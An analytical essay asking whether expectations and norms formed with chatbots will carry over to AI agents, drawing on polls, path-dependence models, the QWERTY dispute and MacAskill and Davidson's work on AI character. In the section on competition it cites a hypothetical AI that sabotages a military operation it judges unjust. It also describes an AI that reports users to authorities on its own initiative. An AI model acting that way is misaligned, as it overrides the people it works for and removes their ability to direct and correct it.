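# Do Today's Expectations of Chatbots Lock In Expectations of More Capable AI Agents?

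## What people expect of chatbots, and what it means for an expectation to lock in

Much of the public has come to know artificial intelligence (AI) through chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. A chatbot mainly answers in conversation and leaves the user to act. The companies that make these products now also sell agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions for a user, such as running code or making purchases. It is not yet known whether people will keep the beliefs and habits they formed with chatbots when they turn to agents and, if they do, whether this will make it harder to supervise agents, trust them to the right degree or write laws about them.

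Suppose an office manager asks a chatbot for three hotels near a conference venue. She looks each one up, discovers that one has closed, and books another herself. Some months later she asks an agent to book rooms for twelve people, within a set budget, by Friday. The agent opens dozens of pages, compares rates, fills in forms and sends her a confirmation. Along the way it shows her one permission prompt, a request for the user's approval before it takes an action, and she clicks yes. She then checks the confirmation as carefully as she used to check the chatbot's replies, and everything on it is true: the hotel exists, the dates are right, and the total is under budget. But the confirmation doesn't show that the agent passed over a refundable rate costing four euros more. This is carry-over, the use of habits from one AI system to deal with another. Her careful checking misses the agent's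 errors because they now occur in steps she never sees.

### Expectations, norms and mental models

An expectation is what a person believes an AI system can do, will do or ought to do. For example, a manager may believe that an agent can read a cancellation policy, that it will skip the small print anyway, and that it ought to ask before spending more than a hundred euros. A demonstration can settle whether a system is able to do something, but only a record of ordinary use shows what it will do. Neither necessarily changes beliefs about what it ought to do, because even an agent that never makes a mistake might still be expected to ask first. A better product could therefore quickly change what people believe agents can do without changing what they believe agents ought to do.

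People also have expectations about how users ought to behave. A user norm is a shared idea of how one should treat or use an AI system, such as being polite to it, checking its answers or letting it act without being asked. One person's habit of typing "thanks" becomes a norm when people start to expect it of one another.

People's expectations of a system come from a mental model, a working picture of what the system is and how it behaves. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, point out that people hold several such models at once, some as generic as "AI" and some as specific as "ChatGPT". A belief about AI in general will probably carry over to any new product called AI, whereas a belief about ChatGPT's chat window may apply only to that window.

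*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) defines an advanced assistant as an artificial agent that plans and executes sequences of actions for a user, in line with that user's expectations. By this definition, how well an assistant does its job depends on what its user expects, so a user whose expectations come from a different kind of product judges it by the wrong standard.

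### What Americans think of first

In February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 US adults to name, in a few words, the first type of AI that came to mind. Chatbots led with 29%, according to Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026). Robots and science fiction, including *The Terminator*, came next with 8%, then images and videos with 7%. Fewer than half a percent of respondents named AI agents, according to the full list of answers in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

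A question about what comes to mind first measures prominence, so someone who answers "ChatGPT" may still know what an agent is. The 29% figure is also well short of a majority. Still, the pattern fits how people use AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% of adults use chatbots and that 86% of those users search for information with them, which makes asking and reading the typical encounter. The other half of adults get their picture of AI from elsewhere, such as films, news or colleagues, so chatbots can shape their expectations only indirectly.

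People's trust in AI depends on the task. When YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 US adult citizens in the spring, 47% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information, and 23% trusted it that much to make ethical decisions. People who ask AI a question mostly need to trust its accuracy, but people who let an agent decide which customers get refunds also need to trust it to make ethical decisions.

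### How people treat chatbots

Politeness is an easy norm to poll on, but people's answers do not match their transcripts. In Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI*, 44% of 2,000 respondents described themselves as polite to AI, 25% as to the point and 7% as sometimes rude. When YouGov asked 3,516 US adults in April 2025 whether people should be polite to chatbots, fewer than half chose any one answer. A later YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, carried by the broadcaster KTVZ as *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds*, found that 43% regularly say "please" or "thank you". The share varied by country and was above half in India, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates.

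Two studies of what people type to chatbots, however, found little politeness. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used a language model to classify the tone of 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. It rated 81.5% as blunt, meaning terse commands with no softening language, and 5.6% as polite. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Among prompts that asked for something, the share with any marker of politeness fell from 16.2% to 10.9%.

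These measures are not strictly comparable, because a person who thanks a chatbot once a week may honestly call herself polite, while the classifier gave each whole conversation a single label. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that many people endorse politeness as a norm but relatively few follow it in a given conversation. Anyone studying whether norms last will have to specify whether they mean the norms people endorse or the ones they follow.

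Šekrst and Karlić found a larger but less visible change in how users set tasks. In 2023, users named the action they wanted, as in "translate this", in 62.9% of the prompts that set a task. By 2025 they did so in only 48.0%, and in the rest they left ChatGPT to infer the action from pasted text or a fragment. Šekrst and Karlić take this as a sign that users have changed their view of what the system can infer. They also concede that ChatGPT's user base grew enormously over that period, so newcomers with different habits could have produced the shift even if existing users hadn't changed theirs.

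Checking is the norm with the most at stake for agents. Chatbot users seem watchful. In Shao and colleagues' sample, the human led and the AI assisted in 72% of conversations, and the share of users who accepted the output as it was fell from 21% on trivial tasks to 13% on those with the highest stakes. But the same users often hand over whole tasks. In 41% of conversations they did not try to break the work into parts, and Shao and colleagues conclude that the prevailing mental model is delegation rather than step-by-step management. The sample covers only the ordinary chat product and excludes Anthropic's agents. Many people therefore already delegate as an agent's users do, but so far they have been able to read everything the chatbot produced.

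People may check a chatbot's work slightly less when it looks finished. In Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index*, users whose conversation with Claude produced a finished artifact were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to ask Claude for its reasoning. Some may have checked outside the chat instead. When Anthropic asked 129 people on its training courses how they check Claude's work, they usually described verifying it against something external. They most often cited a lack of expertise in the subject as the barrier to checking.

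### How much checking is enough

Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is. If a chatbot gets 80 of every 100 answers right, a user who accepts them all lets 20 errors through, which is over-reliance. Under-reliance would be redoing all 100 answers, which catches every error but repeats the work on 80 that were already correct. A better-calibrated user knows roughly where the chatbot fails. She checks 30 answers, 12 of them unnecessarily, and catches 18 of the 20 errors but misses two.

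Suppose she now uses an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time, on a job of 20 steps. If errors are independent and the agent never corrects its own, the chance of an error-free job is 0.98^20, or about 67%. If she still assumes that AI is right 80% of the time, she underrates the agent on each step and overrates it on the whole job, so she wastes time on the steps and accepts the results too readily.

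### Norms for an AI in a human role

Some norms attach to relationships. A boss may give an employee orders and the employee may not give them back, to take the example in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025). What happens to such rules when an AI takes one of the places? Reinecke, Kappes and colleagues, in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Interaction*, an Oxford-led survey, put the question to 432 US adults. They covered four families of norms:

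- care, or support for another's needs without conditions;
- hierarchy, or who has authority over whom;
- transaction, or exchange and repayment;
- mating, or romantic and sexual conduct.

Participants considered these norms in seven relationships: coworkers, supervisor and assistant, teacher and student, mental health provider and patient, customer and seller, long-term romantic partners, and close friends. Depending on the condition, they read about two humans or about a human and a superintelligent AI, set ten years in the future. They rated how far each party should or should not follow each norm.

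People applied some norms of human relationships to AI and changed others. They resisted care and mating norms for an AI in relationships where they strongly endorsed them between humans, such as romance and close friendship. They also wanted the human to have at least as much authority as the AI in nearly every relationship, including those where the human would ordinarily be the junior. For example, they thought a human student should have the same authority as an AI teacher. In other cases, their ratings for AI and for humans were nearly the same. Reinecke and colleagues compared the ratings with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which runs from 0 for identical ratings to 1 for ratings that do not overlap. The gap was 0.08 for romance between teacher and student, which people reject whether the teacher is a human or an AI, and 0.15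 for transaction between romantic partners. Neither difference was statistically significant.

The respondents were judging an imagined superintelligence, so the survey records the norms people hold for a system before they have encountered it, not how they treat ChatGPT. Their answers also don't show where the wish for human authority comes from. It could come from experience with obedient chatbots, from films, or from a dislike of taking orders from machines that is older than both.

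The reluctance over care is probably related to mind perception, the attribution of mental capacities to something. Psychologists usually divide it into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. Anthropomorphism is broader and covers any human trait people ascribe to something nonhuman. Agency and experience turn out to be hard to separate. Pauketat and colleagues told 254 US adults about Corion, a fictional assistant. Some read that Corion acts independently and can turn itself on at any time, while others read that it can do neither. The independent Corion scored about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale of sentience, although the description covered independence and goals, not feelings. In a second experiment, with 256 people, a description of Corion's feelings raised its perceived autonomy by about 37 points.

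Corion is hypothetical, and the contrast was starker than any between real products. But if the effect holds even weakly outside the laboratory, an agent that acts on its own will seem to people to have more of an inner life than a chatbot that waits for a question. The move from chatbots to agents would then change some expectations by itself, whatever people had learned before.

### Persistence, path dependence and lock-in

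An expectation persists if people still hold it later, whatever the cause. A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on the order of early events and not only on present conditions, so more than one outcome must have been possible at the start. Lock-in is path dependence strong enough that an early outcome persists even after a better alternative appears.

A thought experiment with two histories can distinguish expectations that carry over temporarily from those that are path dependent. In one history, the first chatbots answer everything immediately and confidently. In the other, they ask users questions, show their sources and wait for approval. Everyone in both histories then receives an identical agent. *D* is the difference between the two populations in some expectation, such as the share of people who think the agent should ask before it buys anything. If *D* is zero from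 the first day, the early chatbots had no effect on that expectation. If *D* starts out large and shrinks to zero as people use the agent, the effect carried over but experience removed it. If *D* settles above zero, the process is path dependent.

Lock-in also requires that a population is stuck with an expectation that serves it worse than an available alternative. "Worse" has a fairly clear meaning for beliefs about what an agent can or will do, because some predict the agent less well than others. Judging beliefs about what an agent ought to do requires someone to choose a standard. For example, asking before every purchase burdens a user who wants to save time but protects one who has lost money, so the two will disagree about whether a norm of asking has locked anyone in.

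Stable opinion alone does not show that an expectation has locked in. For example, 60% of people might want agents to ask before spending, both now and four years later. The reason may be that agents still make expensive mistakes, or that people object to paying for things they did not choose, whatever tool chose them. Under either explanation, the figure would have been 60% whichever chatbots came first, and *D* would be zero. The preference for human authority that Reinecke and colleagues recorded could likewise last for decades with *D* at zero. Changing opinion does not rule out lock-in either. If support rises from 30% to 50% in one population and from 40% to 60% in the other, the ten-point gap between them remains.

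This limits what the usual data can show. A repeated cross-section puts the same questions to a fresh sample each time, so a change in who answers can look like a change in opinion, a problem Šekrst and Karlić had with their prompts. A panel study avoids this problem by questioning the same people several times. Neither method, including the American polls that have tracked views of AI since 2021, can show what the public would think if it had used other chatbots. An experiment can, if it randomly assigns people to different early systems and then gives them all the same later one, but a laboratory session is a poor substitute for three years of daily use. Comparing places where people started on different chatbots would cover those years, but the places would have to be otherwise alike, since people's behavior toward AI can also differ for reasons no one would attribute to the chatbots,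 as when Indians say "please" to AI more often than Danes do.

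## The case that early expectations will last

The two populations in the thought experiment will permanently keep different expectations only if something stops the new agent from erasing what people learned from the old chatbots. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) suggest several things that might. They work at Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to very capable AI. They define an AI's character as its stable dispositions in ethically important situations, such as how obedient or honest it is.

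MacAskill and Davidson start from the premise that the public does not yet have firm expectations about how AI should behave, and will form them from the AIs it encounters. They think more than one set of expectations could be stable. People might come to see AI as a tool for carrying out the user's will and find it natural for it to help with anything legal, however questionable. Or they might expect AI to have ethical commitments, and be horrified when it helps someone do wrong.

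Suppose a manager at a subscription company tells an AI agent to rewrite a renewal notice so that elderly customers will overlook the cancellation link, and that this is legal. If people see AI as a tool, an agent that objects will seem broken, and the manager will switch to a rival product. But an agent that obeys will cause a scandal if people expect AI to have ethical commitments. In both cases, an AI company does best by building what people already expect, and its product then confirms that expectation.

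MacAskill and Davidson take no position on which outcome is better, so their argument is strictly one for path dependence and not for lock-in.

The premise is unproven, and some evidence goes against it. The Americans in the Oxford-led survey generally wanted humans to have at least as much authority as a superintelligent AI, so expectations on that point look fairly settled. But someone can want authority over an AI and still want it to refuse to trick pensioners, so the choice between the two outcomes may still be open.

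### From users to companies to law

MacAskill illustrated how products shape expectations in an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. Chatbots have always refused some requests, so people are used to it. If people had come to think of AI as a tool like a hammer, he suggested, they could be "up in arms" when it started refusing requests. This is plausible, but we can only observe the history in which chatbots refused some requests from the start.

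Ethical commitments in an agent would also involve more than refusals. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) calls dispositions to benefit society that go beyond refusing "proactive prosocial drives". MacAskill and Davidson imagine an AI that runs logistics for a multinational company and notices suspicious orders of DNA samples and lab equipment, all going to one address. The AI contacts the authorities if its developer trained it to be a good citizen, but does nothing if its developer trained it just to do its job. Chatbots have accustomed people to an AI that refuses requests, but hardly to one that reports somebody on its own initiative. So even if every expectation of chatbots carries over to agents, people have yet to form an expectation about this kind of reporting, and early agents will probably shape it more than chatbots did.

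The next step in the argument is that companies will build what people have come to expect. MacAskill thinks companies currently have a lot of freedom in how their chatbots behave. When a user asks for ethical advice, a chatbot could tell her to look into her heart, decline to advise, set out the arguments or work through the problem with her. He expects all four to do about equally well in the market. But if customers barely care which answer they get, their expectations can't push companies toward any of them. Both claims can be true only if customers are indifferent at first and form strong expectations later. On this reading, a company can choose its chatbot's character fairly freely today but will find it hard to change afterward.

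Many users have objected to such a change at least once, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model with a friendly manner. MacAskill read many of the complaints and concluded that people mostly missed something that had acted like a friend, though commentators had attributed the complaints to a taste for flattery. The episode is evidence that users can become attached to a character, but not that their attachment governs what companies build. MacAskill and Davidson accept that competition will narrow the range of characters on offer.

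Opinion also affects regulation, where MacAskill and Davidson find path dependence even clearer. They cite major changes in attitudes to nuclear power, the pesticide DDT and facial recognition as evidence that opinion is malleable. But these examples fit poorly with the claim that first impressions last, since people had used DDT for years before they turned against it. Early expectations may last longer if they become law, because repealing a statute takes more than a change of mind, and a statute can in turn influence what people expect.

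MacAskill and Davidson argue for each of these steps but don't measure any of them, so they write only that several stable outcomes "seem plausible".

### Persistence inside the companies

Early choices could also persist through training data, without any help from users. Today's products influence what data companies create and collect, and companies train later models on that data. According to Anthropic, a language model can simulate a vast range of characters, and the assistant that users talk to is one of them. If that is right, a large body of text about compliant chatbots would make a compliant assistant an easy character for the next model to simulate.

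Early expectations may also last because employees resist moving away from what they have done in the past. A third possible reason is that each generation of AI systems helps to develop the next. For example, a company might ask its current model to write test cases for a new one. If the current model was trained to treat every objection as a failure, its tests would probably mark the new model down for objecting. MacAskill and Davidson mention these effects only briefly and give no data on how strong they are.

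The comparison of two histories leaves all of this out because both populations in it use an identical agent. If training data, staff habits and AI-written tests differ between the histories, the agents will differ too. People could then abandon every belief they formed with chatbots and still be using an agent that those beliefs had shaped, so *D* would be zero even though the early chatbots had mattered a great deal.

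Early expectations could also persist in what people tolerate and what they value. Customers can strip out a model's ethical constraints by fine-tuning it, which is extra training that adapts a finished model. MacAskill and Davidson can imagine a stable outcome in which the public criticizes companies for allowing this, and another in which hardly anyone minds. They also expect people to form close relationships with AIs as advisers, therapists and friends, and to absorb ethical views from them. Persistence in values would be the hardest to detect, because people would judge the outcome by standards they had learned from the AIs.

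### How an expectation becomes a norm

A norm is harder to change than a private expectation, because anyone who abandons a norm early is out of step with everyone else. In the opinion piece *Shaping new norms for AI*, complex-systems researcher Baronchelli (2024) distinguishes three origins of norms for AI: formal institutions such as governments, informal institutions that have influence but limited power to enforce, and spontaneous convergence among individuals.

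Governments can impose a norm outright, but they may have to do so before they know what the technology will become. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled vehicles to 4 miles an hour on country roads and 2 in towns. It also required a crew of three, one of whom walked 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament repealed the act 31 years later.

Informal institutions have to react even faster. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, the publisher Springer and the journals *Science* and *JAMA* ruled that it could not be listed as an author, and several universities banned its use. Baronchelli points out that such bodies usually write rules for the technology as it stands. They also watch one another, so a whole sector may adopt the rule of the first or most prestigious institution to act, without anyone comparing the alternatives. For instance, a university that copied an early rule on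 disclosing text from ChatGPT may have no rule for a student whose agent collected the data and ran the analysis.

Spontaneous norms tend to emerge in two phases. At first several alternatives compete, possibly for a long time, and the leader keeps changing. Then chance gives one of them a decisive edge, and nearly everyone adopts it very quickly. Usefulness may play only a marginal role in which alternative wins, unless one is much more useful than the others. Baronchelli draws this pattern from mathematical models, laboratory experiments and data on changes in language. An established norm can also fall quickly. In experiments with coordination games in which people tried to agree on a name for something, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn the existing convention.

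Researchers have measured how conventions form and collapse, but only for names and spellings, and Baronchelli's extension of their findings to AI is conjecture. People have practical reasons to check or not check an agent's work, whereas their choice between two names is more or less arbitrary. Baronchelli's observation that AI is developing much faster than norms usually form also weakens the case that early expectations will last. Chatbots may give way to agents while several norms are still competing, which would leave no established norm to carry over. Politeness seems to be at this stage, given how divided Americans were when YouGov asked about it.

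### Why an early lead can last

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, explains how an early lead can become permanent. It begins with an island where everybody gets a car at about the same time and no one cares which side of the road to drive on. At first drivers choose at random. But the more people drive on the left, the safer it is to join them, so once one side is far enough ahead, everyone else chooses it too. The winning side need not be the better one, and small early events, such as a dog running into the road, may decide which side wins.

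Arthur's term for this property is increasing returns: an option becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. In his model, which he published in its best-known form in 1989, people arrive one at a time in random order and choose between options A and B. Half of them have a natural preference for A and half for B. Each person weighs that preference against the number of people who have already chosen each option, picks one and keeps it. In the notation of *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online explanation, someone who naturally prefers B will choose A when

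*a* + *s*·*n*<sub>A</sub> > *b* + *s*·*n*<sub>B</sub>

Here *a* and *b* are the values she puts on the two options in themselves, *n*<sub>A</sub> and *n*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of people who have adopted them, and *s* is what each adopter adds. Rearranging gives

*n*<sub>A</sub> − *n*<sub>B</sub> > (*b* − *a*) / *s*

Someone who prefers B switches to A when A's lead exceeds the strength of her preference divided by the gain per adopter. From then on, even people who prefer B choose A, so each newcomer extends the lead and nothing in the model can reverse it. Arthur proved that if *s* is positive and people keep arriving, one option will eventually reach this point. The order of arrival determines which one, so knowing everyone's preferences is not enough to predict it. Once one option is that far ahead, a small subsidy for the other would have no effect.

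### A worked example

Suppose half of users prefer to let an AI finish a task without interruption (norm A), and half prefer to have it check in before each important step (norm B). To use made-up numbers, each group values its preferred norm 10 units more than the other. Each adopter of a norm makes it worth 0.5 units more to everyone, perhaps because guides, workplace rules and product designs accumulate around it. Users who prefer B therefore switch to A once A has over 20 more adopters than B (10 / 0.5 = 20).

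While people are using chatbots, A builds up a lead of 40, and every new user chooses it. Then more capable agents arrive that can spend money and send messages, so checking in is worth 15 units more than before. For users who already preferred B, the gap grows to 25 units and the threshold rises to 25 / 0.5 = 50. A lead of 40 is worth only 20 units to them, which is no longer enough to make them choose A. The table shows what these users choose at different leads.

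| A's lead | Value of the lead to each user | Choice before agents (gap of 10) | Choice after agents (gap of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | B | B |
| 30 | 15 | A | B |
| 40 | 20 | A | B |
| 60 | 30 | A | A |

This ends A's lock-in, but either option could still win. Users who previously preferred A by 10 units now prefer B by 5, but they will keep choosing A as long as its lead is above 10. If both kinds of user arrive equally often, A's lead moves up and down at random from 40. A locks in again if its lead passes 50, and B locks in if A's lead falls below 10. Because 40 is much closer to 50 than to 10, A still wins about three times in four.

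Whether a norm survives therefore depends on how large its lead is relative to the change. With a lead of 40 users, A would have withstood any improvement in B of less than 10 units, and it would have withstood the full 15 if the agents had come eleven users later, when its lead was 51. The speed of the change matters for the same reason. If B's value had risen by 15 units gradually, while another 100 users arrived, those users would have added 50 units to A's advantage and B would never have caught up. A norm formed with chatbots is therefore most likely to last if AI improves slowly, and most likely to be replaced if agents differ sharply from chatbots and arrive soon.

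These results depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI norms. One is that each adopter keeps adding value. Arthur notes that if the returns level off, both options can survive. In the example, if popularity could add at most 20 units, no lead could outweigh a gap of 25. Another is that people choose once and never reconsider, but someone who uses an agent every day can change her habits on any day. The model also leaves out beliefs about the future. Arthur thought these would usually strengthen the effect when standards compete, because people who expect a standard to win will adopt it and so help it win.

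Neither Arthur nor MacAskill and Davidson measure how much an AI norm gains from each adopter, and the gain surely varies from norm to norm. Someone can thank a chatbot whether or not anyone else does, so politeness probably gains little from each adopter. A norm about when agents should ask for approval could gain much more, because companies set defaults to suit most of their customers and employers write those defaults into their procedures.

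Arthur also described a situation much closer to the move from chatbots to agents, and thought it the most common one in practice. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time. When the conditions change, users and equipment have already adapted to the old technology, so better alternatives cannot catch on. His examples include the programming language FORTRAN, the narrow gauge of British railways and the American color television system. Similarly, reading the answer and checking its facts is a sensible way to supervise a chatbot, but people could keep relying on it after the conditions that made it sensible have changed.

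### The dispute over QWERTY

The standard example of lock-in is the keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose early typewriter jammed when the typist struck certain keys in quick succession. Sholes rearranged the letters to reduce the jams, and the arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs soon avoided the jamming problem, and some used a layout whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was rapidly adopting QWERTY.

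David attributes this to touch typing, which began in the late 1880s on Remington's keyboard, and to three conditions it created. Typists' skills and employers' machines had to match, which he calls technical interrelatedness. The more people used one layout, the cheaper it became for everyone, because employers could find typists and typists could find jobs. The investment in training was also hard to reverse, since typists could not easily retrain. Manufacturers could switch layouts cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists' habits. AI companies may be in a similar position. They can redesign an agent's interface in weeks, but they cannot retrain hundreds of millions of people who are used to typing a request and reading a reply.

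David went further and called QWERTY the "wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists who retrained on a layout patented by August Dvorak gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days of returning to work. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. They retold the story for general readers in *Typing Errors* (1996), an article in Reason that describes how they tracked down the Navy report.

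The report compared 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout, and improved by 75%, with 18 who took further training on QWERTY and improved by 28%. But it measured the two groups differently. It used the first and last tests for the Dvorak group, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY group. Averaging raised the QWERTY group's starting speed and lowered its final speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that the higher starting speed alone cut the group's measured gain almost in half. The report names no authors, but by one account the study was run by Dvorak himself, who owned the patent and was the Navy's leading expert on such studies.

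A more careful test for the US government in the 1950s reached the opposite conclusion. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice, at four hours a day, to type as fast on Dvorak's layout as they had on QWERTY. After that, they improved more slowly than a matched group that practiced on QWERTY. Other studies put the difference between the layouts at a few percentage points at most. This is strong evidence that experienced typists had no good reason to switch, but weaker evidence about beginners, who have nothing to unlearn and would get even a small advantage without retraining.

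The role of chance is also in dispute. Early typewriters could jam when two letters typed in a row sat next to each other inside the machine. Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, measured how often such pairs would come up when typing *A Tale of Two Cities* on an 1896 Remington. The rate was about once every 860 words with QWERTY, compared with every 27 words with Dvorak's layout and every 14 with an alphabetical one. Kay concludes that QWERTY succeeded on technical merit. If so, a different order of early events might well have produced a similar keyboard, which puts even QWERTY's path dependence in doubt.

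No one disputes that people still type on QWERTY, long after typewriters stopped jamming and computers made it almost free to change the layout. It is much less clear whether they lose anything by it, and other evidence of harmful lock-in is hard to find. According to Jane Takes on History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for it in laboratory markets and found no case in which participants stayed with an inferior product. Laboratory markets give habits little time to form, but the result puts the burden of proof on anyone who predicts lock-in. David himself wrote that his story was only an illustration and did not establish how much of the world works this way.

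Of David's three conditions, AI users seem least likely to meet irreversibility. Relearning to type took the government's typists more than 100 hours, while a user needs only one sentence to ask an agent for a record of its steps. Organizations are less flexible. If a hospital has trained its staff to check AI answers, bought software that displays only answers and written both into its procedures, it would have to change all three at once. Expectations are therefore more likely to last where institutions have built on them than where they are only personal habits.

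## The case that use and competition will revise them

MacAskill and Davidson think the strongest objection to their argument is that competition will erase the effects of whatever companies decide about AI character today. If it does, the two populations in the thought experiment will end up with much the same agents, and what they learn from those agents will replace what they learned from different chatbots.

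### What competition selects for

Companies compete for profit, satisfied users and public approval, and countries compete for economic and military power. MacAskill and Davidson set out the objection that these pressures may allow only a narrow range of AI characters. Those characters would be as helpful as possible, would refuse nothing in some settings, such as the military, and might flatter their users. Alternatively, companies may let each customer choose a character.

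Human instructions also limit what an AI's character can do. If anyone can verify the answer to a task, an AI can only supply the answer or withhold it. A user who dislikes an AI's objections can ignore them or split the job into parts. Suppose an agent refuses to hide the cancellation link from elderly customers. The manager at the subscription company asks it to shorten the renewal notice, and the next day asks it to move all links to the foot of the page. Neither request looks wrong on its own, but together they make the link hard to find. The public may expect AI to have ethical commitments, but that expectation has not protected these customers.

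Governments can apply more pressure than customers. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute in which the company opposed the use of its AI in lethal autonomous warfare and in the mass surveillance of Americans. An appeals court upheld the designation two to one, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority held that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute gave the Pentagon sufficient grounds to fear that Claude might be unreliable in military operations. A federal judge's August ruling against the government in a related case remained in effect.

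In March, MacAskill and Davidson had imagined a more dramatic dispute, in which an AI with an exemplary character sabotages a military operation it judges unjust, and the government replaces it with a rival's model that simply follows instructions. In the real dispute, openly stated restrictions were enough for the Pentagon to reject the AI. The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon avoid an AI whose character it dislikes, but does not make Anthropic change that character for anyone else.

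### How far the replies succeed

MacAskill and Davidson reply that competition constrains AI character only loosely. Companies with very different cultures survive in the same market, and Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ meaningfully. At the crucial time there may be only one leading company, or AI may be improving too fast for the market to eliminate choices that cost a little profit. Users are also often open to many kinds of answer, as MacAskill said of ethical advice.

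This is a good defense of the claim that AI character matters, but it does little to show that early expectations will last. If the market has room for four characters, a user can try all four in a week and learn that AIs differ. Companies that can choose a character can also replace it later. Under such loose constraints, an early expectation would last only if something else, such as angry users, held companies to it. Early expectations would be more likely to last if a single company led the market, because everyone would meet the same character and have no rival product from which to learn to expect anything else.

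Another reply is that some changes bring large benefits and cost companies almost nothing. If an AI encourages people to reflect on their values, they may be mildly annoyed, but not enough to switch to another AI. That is plausible for a remark in a chat, but with agents the burden on the user depends on how often the behavior occurs. If a user needs 30 seconds to read and answer a request for approval, an agent that asks at each of 20 steps takes ten minutes of her time, compared with 30 seconds for a chatbot that asks once. The agent also stands idle while she is in a meeting. Competition will therefore probably erode the expectation of being asked for approval sooner than the expectation of honest answers.

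Competition has the least influence over rare situations. Constitutional crises don't happen often enough for a company to win or lose customers by how its AI behaves in one. This is the most convincing of the replies, but competition may still affect crises indirectly. If customers reward obedience in everyday work, companies will train for it, and an AI trained that way may also obey in a crisis. Most users will also never see a chatbot respond to a coup, so they won't form expectations from use that they could carry over to more capable agents.

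MacAskill and Davidson also appeal to path dependence, since the demand that companies compete for depends partly on what people already expect. How much it does varies with the task. A company that buys an agent to fix software can see whether the tests pass, and it will probably drop an agent that fails them, even if its manner is familiar. A person who wants advice about a quarrel with her sister has no such test, so she may judge the advice by standards she formed using earlier chatbots. Competition should therefore revise expectations fastest where users can measure success.

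### How quickly people learn from use

Better agents will change people's beliefs only if people notice the improvement. Suppose a user starts out considering every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior). She then gives a chatbot ten tasks, and it succeeds at four. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method for combining a prior belief with evidence, she estimates the success rate by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of tries. Her estimate is (4 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 5/12, or about 42%.

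She now gets an agent that succeeds at 90% of her tasks. If she regards it as more of the same, the chatbot's record counts in full. After *n* tasks with the agent, her estimate will on average be

(5 + 0.9*n*) / (12 + *n*)

This reaches 0.8 after 46 tasks. If she gives half weight to everything she believed before, including the uniform prior, she needs 23. If she ignores the chatbot's record and starts again from the uniform prior, she needs six. At one task a day, her experience with the chatbot delays her reaching 0.8 by up to 40 days but has no permanent effect. In a population of such users, *D* would shrink to zero.

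Learning from use is messier in practice. The first-time agent users in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) generally did not know what to expect and formed their ideas by trial and error. Some thought they had to break a task into steps, so they typed only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole task. What they learned remained incomplete and specific to the task. Such a user might need new trials for each kind of work, in which case she would learn little from 46 successful bookings about whether to trust the agent with a spreadsheet.

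People also weigh some failures more heavily than others. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes earlier research by Papenmeier and colleagues, who found that a predictive model's errors lowered its perceived accuracy more when the researchers had called the tasks "easy" than when they had called them "difficult" or "impossible". An agent that handles a complicated contract but gets the date wrong may therefore lose more trust than its error count alone would justify.

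### Why low expectations can survive

The calculation also assumes that the user keeps trying. Suppose a success saves her ten minutes and a failure wastes ten. Using the agent is then worthwhile only if her estimate of its success rate is above 0.5. If her estimate is 0.42, she never tries it, so she gets no new evidence and her estimate stays the same however good agents become.

Suppose a second user's chatbot succeeded at six tasks out of ten. Her estimate is 7/12, or 0.58, so she tries the agent. Her estimate will then almost always climb toward 0.9, though about one time in 80, early failures bring it down to 0.5 and she stops too. The two users began 0.17 apart and end up about 0.48 apart. If everyone in one history were like the first user and everyone in the other like the second, *D* would grow, even though both populations had access to the same excellent agent. Three successes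 in a row with the agent would have raised the first user's estimate to 8/15, or 0.53, which is high enough for her to keep using it.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the "hot stove effect". People who overestimate something keep choosing it and discover their mistake, whereas people who underestimate it stay away and don't. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) gives the example of restaurants, where people return to those they like and avoid those where they had a poor experience, even if the food is usually better. Denrell and March conclude that learning from experience is biased against risky and novel alternatives, and an AI agent is both risky and novel.

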